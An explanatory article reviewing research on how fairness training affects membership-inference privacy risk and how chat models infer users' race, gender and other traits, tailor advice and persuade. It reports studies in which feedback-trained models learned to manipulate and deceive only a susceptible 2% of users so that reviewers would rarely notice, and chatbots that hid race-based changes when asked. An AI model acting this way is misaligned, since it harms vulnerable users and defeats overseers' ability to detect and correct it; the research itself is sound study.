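Models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on, and membership attacks exploit this. The attacker guesses that a person was in the training data if the model's error on that person's record is below a cut-off.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, used a separate cut-off for each combination of group and label. They compared ordinary models with models trained towards equalised odds. The risk increased most where the ordinary model had been least accurate. The table shows such subgroups in an artificial dataset and a set of law school records:

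| | Artificial data, ordinary | Artificial data, fair | Law school, ordinary | Law school, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on training records | 47.8% | 81.2% | 43.4% | 54.3% |
| Correct on new records | 41.6% | 53.8% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Membership attack correct | 60.7% | 68.3% | 71.1% | 81.8% |

The fair models improved much more on training records than on new ones. Chang and Shokri conclude that the models had memorised individual records in these subgroups instead of learning general patterns. Training required equal error rates, and memorising a few difficult cases was one way to achieve them.

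The law school subgroup consisted of White students with the unfavourable outcome, who made up 2.7% of the records. The people at greatest risk are therefore not always members of a demographic minority. The figures come from an unusually strong attack, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that best separated training records from new ones, and a real attacker could only estimate those cut-offs.

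The result depends on the fairness method. When Chang and Shokri adjusted a finished model's outputs instead of retraining it, the attack's accuracy for the vulnerable subgroup in the artificial data fell from 63.9% to 55.0%. But this method equalized error rates by reducing the model's accuracy on another subgroup's training records from 85.6% to 48.4%.

Tian and colleagues found that fair image networks were also less vulnerable to membership attacks. On CelebA, the attack's accuracy fell from 59.8% against the biased network to 53.2% against the fair one, because fairness training made the network less confident about most of its training photographs. Accuracy rose to 60.6% when the attacker could compare the two networks. These figures are averages over everyone, so they could hide an increase in risk for a small subgroup. In Chang and Shokri's artificial data, the risk rose for the smallest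 subgroup but barely changed for the larger ones.

A broader comparison suggests that neither result holds generally. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested five fairness methods on decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks. The method that Chang and Shokri used for training reduced membership risk most in random forests but did poorly in the other two model types. Reweighting the training data usually reduced the risk slightly, while another method sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

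Subgroup size predicted exposure more consistently than the fairness method did. The smallest subgroups were the most exposed, with or without fairness training. Suleymanov and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Under simplifying assumptions, the effect of a person's record on the model's score for that person is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training records from their group. A record in a group of 50 therefore has about 100 times the effect of one in a group of 5,000.

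Differential privacy reduced the accuracy of membership attacks to near chance for most subgroups, whichever fairness method the researchers combined it with. But it sometimes reduced the model's accuracy on a subgroup to below 5%. The gaps between groups also often narrowed, mainly because the model became less accurate for everyone.

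## Profiling and persuasion by chat models that infer who the user is

A chat model can use inferred traits against someone without an outside attacker, because it talks directly to that person. It could infer a user's race or age from the conversation and tailor its replies to influence the user more than generic replies would. If fairness training also made the model better at telling groups apart, it would make users easier to manipulate. This harm occurs only if every step holds, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

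### What a model can tell from a user's words

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence in *Beyond Memorization* that language models can profile people from their writing. They collected 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit and labelled them by hand for eight traits, such as sex, location and income. They then had nine models guess these traits from the users' comments. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

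These figures cover only traits that a human reader could also work out. Eight traits for 520 people would give 4,160 labels, but the test included only the 1,066 that the researchers were sure enough of. They had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The results therefore show that GPT-4 could replace a human investigator at far lower cost, but not that most people's writing reveals such traits.

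A chatbot can also ask questions to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4 play both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot acted friendly but was secretly instructed to find out each user's age, sex and where they lived, while the users were instructed not to reveal these details. The chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

Newer studies compare different kinds of clues. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, wrote requests for medical, salary and legal advice that signalled a Black user in four ways. They then asked the models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black":

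| Clue in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the user is Black | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| An earlier conversation by a Black user | below 2% | below 2% |

A third model, OLMo 2 7B, recognised 65.1% of the explicit statements and answered "White" for almost everything else. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" when the prompt contained no clue, so its low figures may partly reflect caution about naming a race. The test measures what a model says when asked, which can differ from what a probe would find inside it.

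Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, looked for such hidden information in real conversations by people who had reported their own traits. They first had Kimi K2.6, a powerful open model, guess these traits from 7,481 conversations. It did better than always naming the largest group for only two of the seven traits, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always naming the largest group would have scored 73.2. They also trained linear probes on two smaller models. When they balanced the data between two groups, the best probes scored about 70, where random guessing would score about 50.

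The earlier probes of Llama 2 were far more accurate, but they were tested on synthetic conversations whose wording alone revealed the traits. Staab and colleagues also had an easier task, because they excluded traits that no human reader could identify and gave the models many comments per person, which reveal much more than a single ordinary conversation.

Small details in a request can still shift a model's guess about the user. An informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, added words about price to otherwise identical requests. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the model's guess about the user's class in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget words such as "cheapest" changed it in 1 of 16.

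### Guesses without evidence, and guesses from the web

Many models will guess a user's demographic group even when the text gives no evidence of it. Panda, Patel and colleagues (*DAIQ*, 2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, class and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. The right response was to decline. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a group for almost every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined.

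The models usually guessed that the user was a White, well-educated man in a city. The questions contained no information about the writer, so these guesses reflect the models' default assumptions and don't measure their ability to tell users apart. A model that assumes every user is a White man isn't profiling them, but it may still give worse advice to users who aren't.

Models with web access can use information from outside the conversation. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and o3 on the usernames of 1,384 people on X who had reported their traits in a survey. The models looked up the accounts and inferred each person's age, gender, class and politics. Both models were right more than half the time on every trait, except o3 on politics.

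More than half is well above random guessing among three or four options, but for some of these traits it is easy to reach. One of the four age categories ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so always answering "adult" would probably have been right more than half the time. The models were most accurate for gender, and seemed to rely partly on names and profile pictures. In a smaller test with invented accounts, they guessed gender about as well when the account was suspended and little else was visible.

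*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that Google's Gemini inferred people's employment status with 62.5% accuracy from the ads they had seen. Always guessing the most common status would have been 56.7% accurate.

### Whether the inference changes the reply

A model may infer who its user is and still give everyone the same advice. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this with 14,000 simulated conversations. Some users opened by stating their gender, race, age group or class, and others gave no such information. All of them then asked for advice over six rounds, on topics that were neutral or stereotypical of a group.

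The researchers trained probes only on the opening statements, including some that revealed nothing. This training could not teach the probes which hobbies or foods go with which group, so they could detect a stereotype only if the model itself had linked the topic to the group. When users who had not stated their race mentioned stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

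Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When users discussed topics stereotypically associated with a gender other than the one they had stated, the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

The models' replies changed less than their representations did. When users who had not stated their race asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more: when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop. When topics conflicted with stereotypes of the user's stated gender, Gemma named the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often in its answers to indirect questions. The other two models showed no consistent increase.

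Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found a similar contrast in career advice from GPT-5. They told it which sport a user played, in a note like those chatbots store about users. The user then asked which of two occupations to try, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. GPT-5 recommended the male one in 82.7% of cases if the sport was associated with men and in 62.5% if it was associated with women. (A caption in the paper suggests that the second figure is for the female one, which would make the difference larger.) When users asked the same question "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to choose in more than 98% of cases.

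GPT-5 may have connected the sports to the jobs directly, without inferring gender, and outsiders cannot inspect its representations to check. In open models, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed the representation of the user towards one gender, which changed the first name the model guessed for the user. They don't report testing whether this also changes career advice. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments are better evidence that such inferences affect decisions, because suppressing those models' internal representations of race and gender nearly closed the gaps between candidates.

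### Replies that change without an inferred group

Tonneau and colleagues compared how a model's advice varied with the race a prompt signalled and with the race the model named when inferring who the user was. Where the inferred race made a significant difference to the advice, it had a larger effect than the signalled race. GPT-5.2's recommended salaries differed by $1,239 between users it inferred to be Black and users it inferred to be White. They differed by only $238 according to the race the prompt signalled, a gap that could be due to chance. Its medical and legal answers did not vary significantly with either.

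OLMo 2 never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet the dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. A model can therefore respond to how people write without naming their race, and perhaps without even representing it. The reading difficulty of a prompt also affected every model's answers in all three kinds of advice.

The topic of an earlier conversation can have a similar effect. In their 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues added a question about salary to the end of real conversations. They then compared the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to pairs of users. These are the average differences:

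| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group adds $4 to $25. Across all models, groups and datasets, the largest significant difference between two groups' average salaries was $883, although recommendations for individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

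However, younger people talk to chatbots about job hunting more often, and conversations about job hunting led to lower recommended salaries. A model that reacted only to the topic would therefore still recommend slightly lower salaries to young people on average, and removing its estimate of their age would not correct this.

### Whether tailored replies persuade better

A reply tailored to the user's group is not necessarily more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant, such as age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4 had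 no statistically significant advantage.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found much less benefit from personal information. In experiments with 19 models and almost 77,000 people in Britain, personalisation increased the average change of opinion by less than one percentage point. Training models to persuade, or telling them to fill their replies with facts, made a larger difference.

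The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 64.4% figure is how often one opponent beat the other, not how far opinions moved, and a small advantage can produce it. Salvi and colleagues also compared GPT-4 mainly with human debaters, so their finding that only the informed version clearly beat the humans does not show how much the information added. Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 80 times as many participants, so their estimate of the benefit is more precise.

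In both studies, the model received information that participants had supplied themselves. A chat model that has to guess this information would often be wrong, especially about race, and would probably gain less.

Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it with positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

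An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.5 points from any user, while a manipulative one earns 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anybody else:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.50 |
| Manipulative with everyone | −0.96 |
| Manipulative only with the susceptible 2% | 0.51 |

Training favours the third strategy, although it gains only 0.01 points on average. The strategy is hard to detect. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

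This resembles a fairness regulariser rewarding a classifier for estimating gender, because both training objectives make it useful to tell people apart. But the chat model infers susceptibility, which need not follow race, gender or age, and its reward comes from users' approval. The experiment does not depend on fairness training. Its users were also simulated, so the results show what training on user approval can produce, but not how often it happens with real people.

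### Whether fairness training contributes

Nobody appears to have measured how well a chat model profiles its users before and after training against bias. The face classifiers are a poor guide for two reasons. Alignment training usually doesn't penalize unequal selection rates, and Sun and colleagues found that alignment strengthened a model's representation of race for names but weakened it for ambiguous words.

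General capability is a simpler explanation for profiling. In the Reddit experiment, the smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, identified 51% of the traits, and the 70-billion-parameter version identified 66%. Pretraining, which comes before any training for fairness, also favors learning about writers, because information about the writer helps predict the next word.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti traced some of these associations to the pretraining text. OLMo 2's training data is public, so they counted how often a sample of it portrayed women and men in each occupation and sport. The more often women appeared in an occupation or sport, the more female the model's representation of a user who mentioned it, with correlations of 0.80 for occupations and 0.78 for sports. These correlations don't prove that the text caused the associations, but they leave little to attribute to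 fairness training.

Capability does not explain when a model will state its guess. In Panda and colleagues' audit, some mid-sized models guessed more than larger ones. The researchers attribute the differences between models mainly to alignment and other training choices.

This suggests that training against bias could also add to the danger by teaching a model not to mention a user's group while its replies still vary with clues to that group. GPT-5 fits this pattern. It declined to guess from neutral questions or to advise people "as a woman", but gave different career advice depending on the user's sport. Such training would not make profiling more accurate, but would make it harder for users and auditors to notice. The evidence is indirect, because outsiders cannot compare GPT-5 with a version that lacks this training.

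### Developers' rules and technical safeguards

Developers' rules have mostly concerned what a model says. In its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI defined "ungrounded inferences" as conclusions about people that the user's text or image does not justify, and said it had trained the model to refuse most requests to guess sensitive traits.

Chat models have mostly complied when asked to infer personal details from text. When Staab and colleagues asked models to profile Reddit users, Llama 2 never refused, Anthropic's Claude refused 2.8% of requests, and Google's PaLM 2 refused 10.7%. Upsetting subjects in the comments, such as domestic violence, may have triggered some of PaLM 2's refusals. Two years later, GPT-4o and o3 never refused to look up people's accounts on X. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that developers block such lookups in public products and allow them only for verified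 researchers. The EU's ban on inferring race or political opinions from biometric data does not cover inferences from what a person writes.

An instruction can stop a model from making many guesses about who the user is, but changing the model's advice is harder. When Panda and colleagues told models to abstain if they lacked evidence, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though some models still guessed the writer's education. Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base their advice on any characteristic of the user, and of the topics they studied, this worked only for political questions.

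Editing the representation has also had mixed results. In the experiments with stereotypical topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues could shift a model's representation of a user back towards the user's stated group. When the user had stated no group, they tried shifting it towards "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group more often in their answers to indirect questions.

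Removing personal details from a text before sending it only partly protects users. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best where people had stated a trait openly. For the traits that human readers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.

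Users can't reliably find out whether a chatbot is profiling them by asking it. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025) reports that several popular chatbots changed their recommendations when users revealed their race, and gave answers that obscured this when users asked about it.

### Which inferences users accept

Chatbots such as ChatGPT let users read and delete the facts stored about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, point out that stored facts differ from inferences. A model asked to help with an email requesting sick leave could infer something about the user's health, job and relationship with their manager, and a list of stored facts might not include those inferences.

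To find out how people feel about such inferences, the researchers built a tool that makes them from a person's ChatGPT history and shows which messages led to each one. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They judged 77% accurate, were mostly more curious than upset, and rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

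Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. One participant felt that even an accurate inference related to gender identity was a violation, given the political climate. Participants also considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not worth the system having.

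Who would use the inference mattered even more:

| Who uses the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 |
| Other companies' apps that act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences and to limit who could use accurate ones. A control that only deletes stored facts would not let them do either. Both wishes are relevant to current products because OpenAI has introduced ads based on the content of conversations.

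The sample was small, and everyone in it used ChatGPT regularly and had agreed to let a research tool analyse their history. More cautious people might be less accepting of such inferences. The tool also showed participants its inferences and the evidence for them, whereas users of a chatbot that quietly adjusts its career advice can't rate the inferences behind it because they never see them.
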